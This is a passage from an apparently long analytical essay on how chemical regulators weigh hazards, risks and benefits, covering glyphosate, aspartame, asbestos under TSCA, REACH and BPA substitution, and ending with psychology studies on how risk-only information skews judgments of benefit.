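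They also disagreed about how to read the animal studies. Suppose researchers divide 200 mice into four equal groups, give them evenly spaced doses starting at zero, and find kidney tumours in 0, 0, 1 and 3 mice. If they compare only the highest-dose group with the undosed one, the result is not significant, because three tumours falling at random among those 100 mice would all land in the high-dose group about 12% of the time. If they test for a trend across all four groups, the result is significant by the usual standard, because four tumours falling at random among all 200 mice would lean this strongly towards the higher doses only about 2% of the time.

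IARC's group relied on trends of this kind in mice. All but one of EFSA's experts discounted them because no single dose group differed significantly from the undosed animals. They also noted that the results were inconsistent between studies and that the increases appeared only at very high doses. A trend test is better at detecting rare tumours, but researchers who test many organs in many studies will find some trends by chance. The experts faced the same choice between false alarms and misses that Douglas described in the dioxin research.

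Finally, the two bodies reviewed different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also had unpublished company studies, including five on rodents that IARC's group had not seen. Defenders of IARC complained that outside scientists couldn't check EFSA's work. Boobis and colleagues reply that the law requires pesticide makers to supply safety studies, that these follow strict international standards, and that regulators see all the raw data. Many of the studies of mechanisms used commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA was assessing glyphosate itself.

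Some people on both sides had interests in the outcome. Boobis and colleagues' paper had ten authors. One worked for Syngenta, a pesticide maker, and nine had served with the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded largely by food and chemical companies. Three had served on the joint pesticide meeting, whose conclusion the paper cites in support. On the other side, three of the scientists who publicly defended IARC's finding against EFSA were advising a US law firm involved in glyphosate lawsuits. One of those three had attended IARC's meeting as an invited specialist, a role with no say in the classification.

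Better information about glyphosate's benefits to farmers would not have resolved any of these disagreements. A better explanation of the difference between hazard and risk would not have resolved the one between IARC and EFSA either.

### Aspartame: a hazard class and a safe dose on the same day

Aspartame is a sweetener in diet drinks, chewing gum and many other products. In July 2023 IARC put it in Group 2B, citing limited evidence that it causes liver cancer in people. On the same day a separate panel, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, kept aspartame's acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. This is the amount someone can consume every day for life without appreciable risk to health.

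For a 70-kilogram adult, the limit is 40 × 70 = 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet drink might contain 200 to 300 milligrams, so the adult could drink 9 to 14 cans a day before reaching the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food. The two findings are compatible. IARC reported weak evidence that aspartame might be able to cause cancer, and the committee found no convincing reason to think people were consuming too much.

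The aspartame announcement was a clear improvement on the meat announcement, since anyone who read about the hazard could also find out how much was too much. But Reuters had reported IARC's upcoming classification about two weeks earlier, so the first headlines called aspartame a possible carcinogen without including the committee's conclusion.

Neither panel weighed the benefits of sweeteners. WHO had considered those in a separate guideline two months earlier. It found no long-term benefit for body fat, so it advised people not to use sugar substitutes to control their weight. Someone deciding whether to give up diet drinks therefore needed both panels' findings and the guideline.

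The joint announcement followed a coordination agreement that IARC and WHO had used on an interim basis since 2018. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) sets out a revised draft, which IARC presented to its governing council in May 2026. When a hazard finding and a risk assessment are both available or imminent, the two bodies can choose spokespeople together and issue joint press materials, which give readers some idea of the dose. For agents in food, IARC has to agree the timing with the panels that assess food additives and pesticide residues. WHO's press office can comment on IARC's press release, but it has no role in the scientific summary, which the working group and IARC's scientists write to keep the finding independent.

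### Are hazard-only classes outmoded?

Boobis and colleagues argue that IARC's scheme rests on a mistake from the mid-twentieth century. Scientists then thought they could divide chemicals into a few carcinogens and many harmless substances, and eliminate the carcinogens. But when researchers fed rodents the highest doses the animals could tolerate, about half of the chemicals tested, including natural ones, caused tumours. Many of these chemicals do so only above a threshold dose, or through mechanisms that don't operate in people. Boobis and colleagues calculate that the doses needed to cause cancer can differ by a factor of ten million within a single category. They point out that Group 1 includes both processed meat and mustard gas, which nobody should treat alike.

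Critics blame hazard-only classification for health scares, wasted research money and the loss of useful products, which less well-studied substitutes may replace. They report that about 60% of the medicines tested in rodents caused tumours, including statins, which lower cholesterol, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. A strict hazard rule would have kept both off the market.

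The medicines are a good argument against automatic bans like the Delaney clause, but a weaker argument against hazard findings. Drug regulators approved statins because they could consider rodent tumours alongside the likely dose and the benefits to patients.

Boobis and colleagues also overstate how rigid IARC's scheme is. They complain that its warnings are never withdrawn, but in 1999 IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 because research had shown that it caused bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. They describe such schemes as designed to put as many chemicals as possible into the most severe category, but only 135 of the 1,060 agents in ChemRadar's count, or about 13%, are in Group 1, even though IARC mostly studies agents already suspected of causing cancer.

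Dana Loomis and other IARC scientists replied to their critics in a 2017 letter, which Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* summarises. They said the critics had largely ignored studies of people, which measure the effects of real exposures, and had confused the scientific evaluation of hazards with the political process of managing risks. They called the demand for a full risk assessment before any action "a political stance, not a scientific one".

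They were right about that, because waiting for a full assessment can leave people exposed to harm for years. But acting on the hazard alone is a political choice too, and IARC's rulebook allows for action "directly as a result of the hazard identification". Boobis and colleagues therefore had some grounds for accusing IARC, in their reply to the letter, of encouraging people to skip the later steps.

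The two sides ended the exchange closer than their papers' titles suggest. Boobis and colleagues accepted that hazard classes might be useful for poorly tested chemicals and for habits such as diet. They objected to IARC classifying "data-rich compounds that require regulatory approval", such as pesticides. Food Packaging Forum noted that they didn't explain who should decide when a chemical has enough data. The 2026 draft procedure partly answers that question by letting WHO ask IARC to drop an agent whose risk WHO has recently assessed, if a hazard review would add nothing new. IARC's director makes the final decision.

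Boobis and colleagues prefer schemes like the EPA's, which can describe a substance as likely to cause cancer above a certain dose and not likely to below it. Such a scheme would help in cases like processed meat, where people misjudged the size of the danger. It would have done little to resolve the dispute between IARC and EFSA over glyphosate. Readers would also still have to look elsewhere for information about a substance's benefits.

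### Warning labels under Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. State law requires officials to list substances that IARC has identified as causing cancer in people or animals. Officials therefore added glyphosate in 2017 without having to resolve the disagreement between IARC and the EPA over whether it causes cancer.

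A California law attached duties to IARC's classification, but a business needn't give a warning if it can show that exposure is low enough to pose no significant risk. For glyphosate, the state set that level at 1,100 micrograms a day. The law starts from the hazard and makes the business prove that the risk is low. It takes no account of benefits, but it doesn't ban anything either, so a gardener can read the label and still buy the weedkiller.

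Farm groups and Monsanto sued, and the warning never became compulsory for glyphosate. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking it, ruling that the state couldn't force companies to convey such a disputed message about their own products. The disagreement over the evidence ended up in court because IARC's classification automatically triggered the warning requirement.

Warnings can also lose their effect when there are too many of them. Boobis and colleagues argue of hazard categories in general that people respect a severe category when it contains only severe dangers, and stop paying attention as it fills with milder ones.

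### The Roundup lawsuits

IARC's finding had much larger consequences in American courts. It led more than 100,000 people with cancer or their families to sue Monsanto for failing to warn them about Roundup, according to the ABA Journal, a magazine for US lawyers. Bayer has spent about $11 billion on settlements.

John Durnell, one of the plaintiffs, sued in Missouri in 2019 after using Roundup for about 20 years and developing non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's label had carried no cancer warning. Monsanto appealed, arguing that federal pesticide law didn't allow Missouri to require such a warning. The law requires manufacturers to use the EPA-approved label and forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

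The US Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto by 7 votes to 2 on 25 June 2026. Hjelmaas explains the reasoning in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The EPA had approved the label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto couldn't lawfully add one without the agency's permission, so a verdict punishing Monsanto for leaving it out conflicted with the federal requirement. Durnell had argued that Missouri and the federal government both simply required adequate warnings, but the majority found this too general because the EPA controls each label so closely.

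Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. She argued that the real federal requirement was the continuing ban on misleading or inadequate labels. The EPA can approve a label and later find that it breaks that ban, so in her view an approved label isn't necessarily lawful, and a state could enforce the same ban without adding to it.

The Court ruled that when a state jury and the EPA disagree about what a pesticide label should contain, the EPA's decision stands. It didn't decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Hjelmaas expects the ruling to defeat the main legal claim in thousands of remaining cases.

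The lawsuits arose mainly from the disagreement over evidence. IARC's classification didn't oblige anyone to sue, and each plaintiff still had to persuade a jury. Some jurors may have mistaken a hazard for a risk by taking "probably carcinogenic" to mean that Roundup had probably caused the plaintiff's cancer. The verdicts don't show how often this happened.

It is hard to say whether the $11 billion was a cost of distortion. Bayer paid heavily for a false alarm if glyphosate doesn't cause lymphoma, but if it does, the settlements compensated people whom Monsanto should have warned. Monsanto has also replaced glyphosate with other weedkillers in the Roundup it sells for home gardens. IARC's finding on glyphosate doesn't show whether these are safer, so gardeners may have switched from a well-studied chemical to others that scientists know less about.

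### National bans

The ABA Journal reports that some countries banned glyphosate after IARC's finding, but the timing alone doesn't show that the finding caused the bans. Sri Lanka banned glyphosate in 2015, a few months after IARC's announcement, but its government was mainly worried about an epidemic of kidney disease among farmers, which IARC had not studied. In 2018 it lifted the ban for tea and rubber plantations, where growers had struggled to control weeds. The reversal suggests that the government had neglected glyphosate's benefits to these plantations. But it would be wrong to attribute that neglect to a cancer classification when the government's main concern was kidney disease.

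IARC's 2A finding on glyphosate started a long political fight in the European Union, but it had no legal power to end the chemical's sale there. EU law can bar a pesticide almost automatically if it is classified as a carcinogen, but the law uses the EU's own classes, not IARC's. The EU did not put glyphosate in a class that would have triggered this rule, and in 2023 it renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years.

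## At what point do chemical laws let benefits count?

If the European Union had put glyphosate in one of its two highest cancer classes, the weedkiller's value to farmers would hardly have counted. US regulators would have weighed the same finding against crop yields and the cost of other ways to kill weeds. Under other chemical laws, benefits start to count at various points between these two. The laws also differ in who bears the burden of proof, which can matter as much as when benefits are considered.

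| Law | When benefits count | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney clause, US food additives (1958) | Never, once an additive causes cancer in people or animals | The company |
| US pesticide law | Together with the risk, except for residues in food | The company |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), 1976 to 2016 | Together with the risk | The regulator |
| TSCA since 2016 | After the regulator finds an unreasonable risk | The regulator |
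| EU pesticide law (2009) | Only in narrow exceptions, once a substance falls in a barred hazard class | The company |
| REACH, the EU's main chemicals law: restrictions | When a second committee reports, before the final decision | The regulator |
| REACH: authorisations | When a company asks to keep using a listed substance | The company |

### Never, or all at once

The Delaney clause doesn't let regulators weigh benefits or the size of the risk. In 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two cosmetic dyes under a matching clause for colourings. It estimated that the lifetime cancer risk from one of them, Orange No. 17, was no more than 1 in 19 billion. A federal appeals court struck down the approval the next year because the clause made no exception for trivial risks.

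Congress, rather than FDA, weighed the benefits of saccharin. When FDA moved to ban it in 1977 because of bladder tumours in rats, saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and dieters and diabetics protested. Congress suspended the ban within months and required a warning label instead. It dropped the label in 2000, after research had shown that the rats' tumours had little relevance to people.

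Regulators can take decades to apply even an inflexible rule. FDA barred the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because it caused thyroid tumours in male rats, but still allowed it in sweets and cocktail cherries. FDA didn't withdraw permission to use it in food until January 2025, and gave manufacturers until 2027 to comply. It said that the hormonal mechanism behind the tumours doesn't occur in humans, but that the Delaney clause required it to act anyway.

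US pesticide law is at the other extreme. It requires EPA to refuse pesticides that pose an unreasonable risk, and its definition of "unreasonable" takes into account economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. Such a law can still produce a ban. In 1972 EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT on American crops but kept its use against disease. Because the main substitute on cotton, methyl parathion, was far more poisonous to the people handling it, he delayed the ban by about six months to give farmers time to learn to use the substitute safely.

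Even under this law, EPA can't weigh every risk against benefits. Since 1996, it has had to judge pesticide residues in food almost entirely on health grounds. It can weigh a pesticide's risks to farmworkers against the value of the crop, but it has little room to do the same for risks to people who eat the food.

### How EPA lost its asbestos ban

Congress passed TSCA in 1976 to control industrial chemicals, and EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Manufacturers had used asbestos, a fibrous mineral, for decades in insulation, brakes, pipes and roofing. By the mid-1980s scientists attributed between 3,300 and 12,000 cancer cases a year in the United States to it, nearly all of them fatal, and officials didn't seriously dispute the hazard. But EPA could ban a chemical already on the market only if the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", and it had to consider the economic effects of a ban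 as well as the effects on health. It also had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would work.

EPA announced its plans for asbestos in 1979 and issued the ban in July 1989. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used EPA's internal records to reconstruct the decade between. The White House budget office was the main cause of delay. After lobbying by the asbestos industry, it pressed EPA to hand the problem to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. It also wanted EPA to show that the benefits exceeded the costs in dollars. EPA officials objected on principle to putting a price on life, so they put dollar values only on benefits such as avoided hospital bills and lost wages. The budget office gave way after a congressional investigation, but EPA never did the fuller calculation.

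By EPA's estimate, the final rule would cost about $450 million and prevent 202 cancers by the year 2000. Asbestos companies sued, with support from the government of Canada, which had an asbestos mining industry. In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, threw out most of the ban. Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. The Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel, which had four main complaints:

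- EPA had compared the ban only with leaving asbestos unregulated. It hadn't worked out how many lives warning labels or limits on use would save, so it couldn't show that a ban was the least burdensome option.
- EPA relied heavily on benefits it hadn't counted, such as protecting the general public and preventing exposures after 2000. The court said uncounted benefits could tip a close case but were no "trump card".
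- EPA discounted future cancers from the date of exposure, although the illness often appears decades later. Correcting this would have made the ban look worse.
- EPA hadn't dealt properly with the dangers of substitutes. The industry claimed that some replacement fibres might cause cancer and that cars without asbestos brakes might crash more often.

EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save three lives. The judges remarked that more people would die from swallowing toothpicks over the same period.

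### Would a better calculation have saved the ban?

Rothschild argues that EPA could have justified the ban by the court's method. EPA's guidelines at the time gave a range of values for a life saved, averaging $3.7 million. At that average, 202 lives are worth about $747 million, well above the $450 million cost. But most of the deaths lay far in the future, and when Rothschild discounts them at 3% a year, the benefits fall to about $330 million, less than the cost.

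Rothschild finds a clear net benefit by adding people whom EPA had left out. In 1984 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the lifetime cancer risk from asbestos in city air was up to 7 in 100,000. About 175 million Americans lived in urban areas, which implies up to 12,250 cancers. However, the Academy warned against treating its numbers as "definitive estimates", and a ban on new products wouldn't have removed the asbestos already in buildings. Rothschild makes a good case that EPA understated the benefits of a ban, but it is hard to say by how much.

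EPA had in effect given the judges the reverse of a risk-only assessment, describing the costs of acting in detail but leaving out much of the harm. If the deaths EPA left out would have changed the judges' minds, omitting them distorted the decision, just as omitting benefits can.

The case shows how weighing costs and benefits early can block action. EPA had to win arguments about costs, alternatives and substitutes before it could restrict anything, and asbestos stayed on sale while it tried. Some people thought the law should work this way. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defended the decision as a check on wasteful regulation.

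But the court didn't forbid a second attempt. EPA's general counsel at the time, E. Donald Elliott, thought the judges mainly wanted evidence that EPA had considered milder measures and had sensible reasons for rejecting them. EPA didn't attempt another ban under that part of TSCA until Congress changed the law. Rothschild attributes EPA's inaction largely to politics and low morale.

### Congress moves the weighing to a later step

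Many campaigners and legislators blamed cost-benefit analysis for the failure of the asbestos ban, and in 2016 Congress amended TSCA. EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors" (the statute, as quoted in *Labor Council v. EPA*). If the risk is unreasonable, EPA must regulate the chemical "to the extent necessary" to end that risk.

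EPA considers costs, benefits and available substitutes at this second step, when it chooses between possible rules. It can also temporarily exempt critical uses that have no safer alternative. Congress also removed the requirement that EPA choose the "least burdensome" rule. Outside the exemptions, EPA must remove an unreasonable risk however useful the chemical is, though its usefulness can affect how EPA does so.

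A recent example is 1,2-dichloroethane, which manufacturers use to make the raw material for PVC plastic. Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound Q2 2026* (2026) reports that EPA found an unreasonable risk in 15 of the chemical's uses, all because of exposure at work. EPA made that finding without considering its benefits, and now generally has a year to propose a rule.

The word "unreasonable", however, seems to call for a comparison with something. Keller and Heckman's *More Musings on Unreasonable Risk* points out that neither Congress nor EPA has ever defined the term. EPA relies partly on numerical benchmarks, such as an added cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for workers. The Environmental Defense Fund (2020), a campaign group, complained that EPA had taken its benchmark for workers from OSHA, whose own law requires it to consider non-risk factors. If the group is right, costs had re-entered the risk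 finding through that benchmark.

In Congress, Democrats agreed to limit states' powers in return for removing cost considerations from the risk finding. If EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't restrict it for the uses EPA examined. An assessment that understates the danger can therefore block state protections across the country.

### The second asbestos ban and the first defeat

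EPA used the new procedure to ban chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind that US companies still imported. The March 2024 rule immediately ended imports for making chlorine, but gave plants that already used asbestos five to twelve years to convert. Some of that chlorine disinfects drinking water. The usefulness of asbestos therefore influenced the timetable, after EPA had decided that the risk was unreasonable.

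In June 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan three weeks later, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. The legal challenges to the rule went to the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the 1989 ban. Industry groups argued that EPA had gone too far. A union objected that EPA had given interim protection to workers in titanium dioxide plants but not to other chemical workers. Health groups wanted EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos.

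In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), the court dismissed all the challenges to EPA's asbestos ban on 19 November 2026 because none of the challengers had properly shown a right to sue. The industry groups' opening brief contained only a couple of sentences on the point. The ban stands, and *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. But the judges did not consider whether EPA had justified the ban.

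Two months earlier, the same court had struck down EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the rule prohibited 40 of 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13, including an average exposure limit of 2 parts per million over a working day. OSHA's limit was 25 parts per million.

The court objected to how EPA had determined the risk. EPA had given one verdict on the whole chemical, but the judges read TSCA as requiring a separate verdict on each use. EPA had also assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, and the judges found too little evidence for that assumption. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) stresses that TSCA requires EPA to support its decisions with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than most US agencies face.

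Protective equipment had mattered in the first asbestos case too. In the 1980s EPA assumed that workers would use it, which lowered the estimate of how many lives a ban would save. Under the amended law, EPA assumed that they wouldn't, which raised the estimated risk. Congress had removed costs from the first step, but people who disagreed about the costs could still dispute the assumptions about risk.

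EPA has proposed changing those assumptions. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* describes the proposal, which would be the third version of the evaluation procedure since 2016. It would drop the single verdict and let EPA leave out some uses and exposures. According to Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026*, EPA could also leave out exposures that its other programmes already address. Suppose a solvent reaches people through workplace air, drinking water and consumer products, and each exposure is just under half the benchmark. Without considering benefits, an assessor who adds up all three may find an unreasonable risk, while one who leaves out the water may not.

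### Europe: benefits by exception

Since 2009 the EU has barred pesticides in its top two cancer classes unless human exposure is negligible. It has similar cut-offs for some other hazards, such as hormone disruption. The law allows a temporary exception for some of these substances if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to their crops.

National governments can also issue emergency permits for up to 120 days. Several used them repeatedly to let sugar beet growers plant seeds treated with neonicotinoids, insecticides that the EU had restricted in 2018 because of the risk to bees. The EU's highest court ended this practice in January 2023. Exceptions like these let benefits count, but they can also become a routine way to avoid the rule.

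REACH handles the most worrying industrial chemicals in several steps:

1. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) lists a substance as being of very high concern, usually because of its hazards alone.
2. The European Commission can then set a date after which companies need permission to use it.
3. A company that wants to continue applies for authorisation. If scientists can identify a safe level of exposure and the company stays below it, the company can qualify without any weighing of benefits.
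4. Otherwise the company has to show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

Two committees examine each application. The Committee for Risk Assessment considers the danger and how well the company controls it, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis considers the benefits and the alternatives. The Commission then decides, with a vote by member states. The same committees advise on restrictions, which limit a substance for everyone. The risk committee has nine months to give its opinion on a restriction and the socio-economic committee has twelve, so the Commission gets both opinions before it acts.

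When companies bear the burden of proof, doubt about whether alternatives exist counts against permission. In 2016 the European Commission let a company keep selling lead chromate pigments for uses such as road markings. Sweden, which had long managed without them, challenged the decision in court. EU judges annulled the permission in 2019 because the Commission had granted it while still unsure whether suitable alternatives existed. In the American asbestos case, doubts about the alternatives had counted against the ban.

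Campaigners defend the EU's reliance on hazards partly because information about exposure is often missing. According to Food Packaging Forum, the Swedish environmental group ChemSec argues that nobody can fully know how people use a substance or where its waste ends up, and that industry can use calls for more data to delay decisions. These are good reasons to let regulators act before they know the full risk, but weaker reasons to ignore benefits, since a company usually knows what its product is for.

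### When the replacement is no safer

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Manufacturers used it in hard plastics, can linings and the coating on till receipts. The EU barred it from baby bottles in 2011 as a precaution, although its food safety agency still considered normal exposure safe. Some bottle makers switched to a plastic based on a close relative, bisphenol S (BPS). Rochester and Bolden (2015) reviewed 32 studies of BPA substitutes and found that BPS was about as hormonally active as BPA.

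The replacement of BPA in receipt paper is a standard warning about acting on a hazard alone, but EU regulators also considered the likely substitute and the costs of a ban. France proposed an EU-wide ban on BPA in receipt paper in 2014. The risk committee agreed that the paper endangered the unborn children of pregnant cashiers, and warned that BPS, the likely replacement, might have similar effects. The socio-economic committee thought the costs would probably exceed the health benefits, but noted that a small cost to many people would protect a vulnerable few.

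The Commission imposed the ban, which took effect in January 2020, and many paper makers switched to BPS. Three years later, the EU listed BPS as a substance of very high concern because it can harm reproduction and disrupt hormones.

So the switch to BPS followed a full risk assessment, an analysis of costs and benefits, and an explicit warning. More information about BPA's benefits wouldn't have prevented the switch, because the EU had restricted BPA and left a similar chemical on sale. Its 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging partly avoids this problem by also covering other bisphenols that regulators have classed as hazardous.

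Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, gave a general account of such cases. They distinguished the "target risk", which a measure is meant to reduce, from the "countervailing risks" it creates. They then sorted the countervailing risks by who bears them and what kind of harm they do:

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: cashiers handle BPS instead of BPA | Risk transfer: a factory blows toxic fumes out of its workshop and into the street |
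| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: a town cuts chlorine by-products and its residents catch infections | Risk transformation: mechanics avoid cancer from asbestos brakes, but drivers crash |

Let T be the harm a restriction prevents, C the harm from whatever replaces the product, and B the other benefits people lose. The restriction is worthwhile if T is greater than C + B. Suppose T is 50 and B is 10. If the substitute is harmless, the restriction has a net benefit of 40. If the substitute is as harmful as the original, C is 50 and the restriction does 10 units of net harm. A risk-only report on the original product gives T and a benefits report adds B, but the decision in this example depends on C.

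Graham and Wiener recommended looking for "risk-superior" measures, which reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Training farmers to handle methyl parathion was a small step in that direction.

People can also misuse this kind of analysis. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, objected that analysts tend to look for the hidden dangers of regulation and neglect its hidden benefits. Opponents of a restriction can raise dangers that are mostly speculative. In 1991, the Fifth Circuit took seriously the warning that brakes without asbestos could cause car crashes, even though drivers in Europe already used them. A regulator that has to disprove every such claim may never act, but ignoring them all will sometimes lead to harmful substitutions, such as BPS for BPA.

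### Did moving the weighing lead to more restrictions?

These laws are hard to compare because they differ in much more than the timing of benefits. A food additive needs permission before anyone can sell it, while asbestos had been on sale for generations before regulators restricted it. American judges examine an agency's evidence closely, and European regulators can ask companies for data that EPA has often had to do without.

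Comparing TSCA before and after 2016 avoids some of these problems, since the agency and the courts stayed the same. In its first 40 years, EPA restricted only five existing chemicals under the relevant section, including PCBs, which Congress had specifically ordered it to act on. Between the 2016 amendments and January 2025, EPA completed five rules under the new procedure, on asbestos, methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. That is nearly five times the earlier rate, although the court has since struck down the methylene chloride rule.

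Moving the weighing of benefits to a later step probably helped, but Congress also gave EPA deadlines, new funding and a duty to keep evaluating chemicals. Asbestos was also easier to ban in 2024 than in 1989 because most companies had already stopped using it.

The new procedure is still slow. In 2026, Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* counted fourteen chemicals for which EPA still had to propose rules and three more for which it had to complete them. One of the three was 1-bromopropane, the harmful substitute for methylene chloride. *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst, 2026) reported that EPA also postponed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals in July 2026.

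The EU has restricted more chemicals. REACH's list of restrictions has about 80 entries, though more than 50 came from older laws. For substances on REACH's separate authorisation list, the Commission has authorised hundreds of specific uses and refused very few. This could mean that the test is lenient, or that companies with weak cases don't apply. For many substances on that list, no company has applied.

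Chemical regulation is slow in Europe too. The European Environmental Bureau (2022), a federation of campaign groups, argued in *The Need for Speed* that the EU takes about a decade to control a harmful chemical. The Commission had planned to propose a reform of REACH by the end of 2025, partly to simplify these procedures, but missed that date after its internal review board rejected the supporting analysis.

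ECHA estimated that the restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020 would bring health benefits of about €2.1 billion a year, at a cost of €0.5 billion. If that is roughly right, the EU wasn't generally restricting chemicals whose benefits outweighed their harms. But the estimate covers only restrictions that officials thought worth proposing. It leaves out useful products that companies abandoned once ECHA listed an ingredient, or never developed because they expected a ban.

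## Do people judge differently when they are told only about risks?

Even if a law specifies when benefits count, an official who has only a risk report must guess what the benefits are, and reading about the dangers may change her guess. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1990s, mostly by asking students or online volunteers to read short texts and rate technologies.

### The affect heuristic

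In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who judge an activity or technology to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit. The pattern held on two measures and was linked to how favourably each person viewed the activity overall.

This is odd, because societies tend to ban or abandon dangerous things that have little use. Among the things that remain, the riskier ones should, if anything, be more beneficial.

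*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed an explanation based on "affect", which *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines as the sense of goodness or badness that people attach to something. On this account, people asked about either the risk or the benefit of nuclear power consult the same feeling about it, because that is easier than working out an answer. Anything that makes nuclear power feel worse should therefore raise its perceived risk and lower its perceived benefit.

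If the feeling is a shortcut, people in a hurry should rely on it more. Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian psychology students rate 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. For each item, the researchers correlated the students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings. The correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. When they instead correlated each student's risk and benefit ratings across the items, the gap was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only borderline significant.

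Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a risk-only report. At the University of Oregon, 219 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read about only the risks or only the benefits, described as either high or low. The high-risk text on nuclear power covered accidents, radioactive waste and plutonium. The instructions stated that the technologies also had benefits but that the text wouldn't cover them, much like the notices in many risk reports.

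The notice didn't prevent the effect. In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average rating of whichever the text hadn't addressed, risk or benefit, moved as predicted. For example, after students read that nuclear power was low in risk, their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students were much less consistent. Each text was meant to change one rating, and that rating moved in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and stayed the same 31% of the time.

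### A larger replication

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 adults in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did not address.

| Text | Rating it did not address | Predicted change | Actual change, on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
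| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but reading that a technology had little benefit didn't make people think it was riskier. This may be because they know that dangerous technologies are seldom allowed unless they are useful, or because information about benefits evokes weaker feelings than information about risks. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect, since people might reach the same ratings by reasoning.

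Some participants may have taken "beneficial" to mean beneficial on balance. Someone who learns that nuclear power is more dangerous than she thought can sensibly lower her estimate of its net benefit. She makes a mistake only if she then weighs that lower estimate against the risk, which counts the danger twice.

A one-point drop in estimated benefit can change a close decision. Suppose an official treats benefit and risk ratings as comparable and approves a technology when its benefit exceeds its risk. She rates the benefit 7 and the risk 5, then reads a report with good evidence that the risk is 6.5. She still approves if her benefit rating stays at 7, but refuses if it falls to 6. In that case, the report has distorted her decision if 7 was the best available estimate.

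If advertising had persuaded her that the benefit was 7 when it was really 6, the same drop would have corrected her estimate. A risk-only report can therefore correct an exaggerated view of the benefits, but only by luck, because the size of the drop depends on how alarming the risks seem, not on evidence about the benefits.

### Benefit statements can mislead too

The high-benefit texts lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points, although they didn't mention safety. The one on nuclear power, for example, discussed oil imports and economic growth. A report that opens with benefits could therefore make readers take the later chapters on danger less seriously. Assessors who study the benefits before they estimate the risk might be affected in the same way, which is a reason to have different people assess benefits and risks.

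The effect was smaller than the one-point drop in perceived benefit after a high-risk text. These participants read about only one side, so their results don't show whether a report covering both sides would leave readers slightly too cautious. Efendic and colleagues also gave 192 people information about both risks and benefits. This group was the most relevant in the study to whether adding benefits would change a reader's verdict, but they left it out of their analysis because it couldn't test the inverse relationship.

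### Judging one option or several

People also judge a thing differently when they can compare it with something else. In a 1996 study, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one. Students who saw only one offered $24 for the new-looking one or $20 for the torn one.

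Hsee's explanation was that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see one option alone (separate evaluation), they give too much weight to whatever is easy to judge. Seeing the options side by side (joint evaluation) lets them use the number of entries as well.

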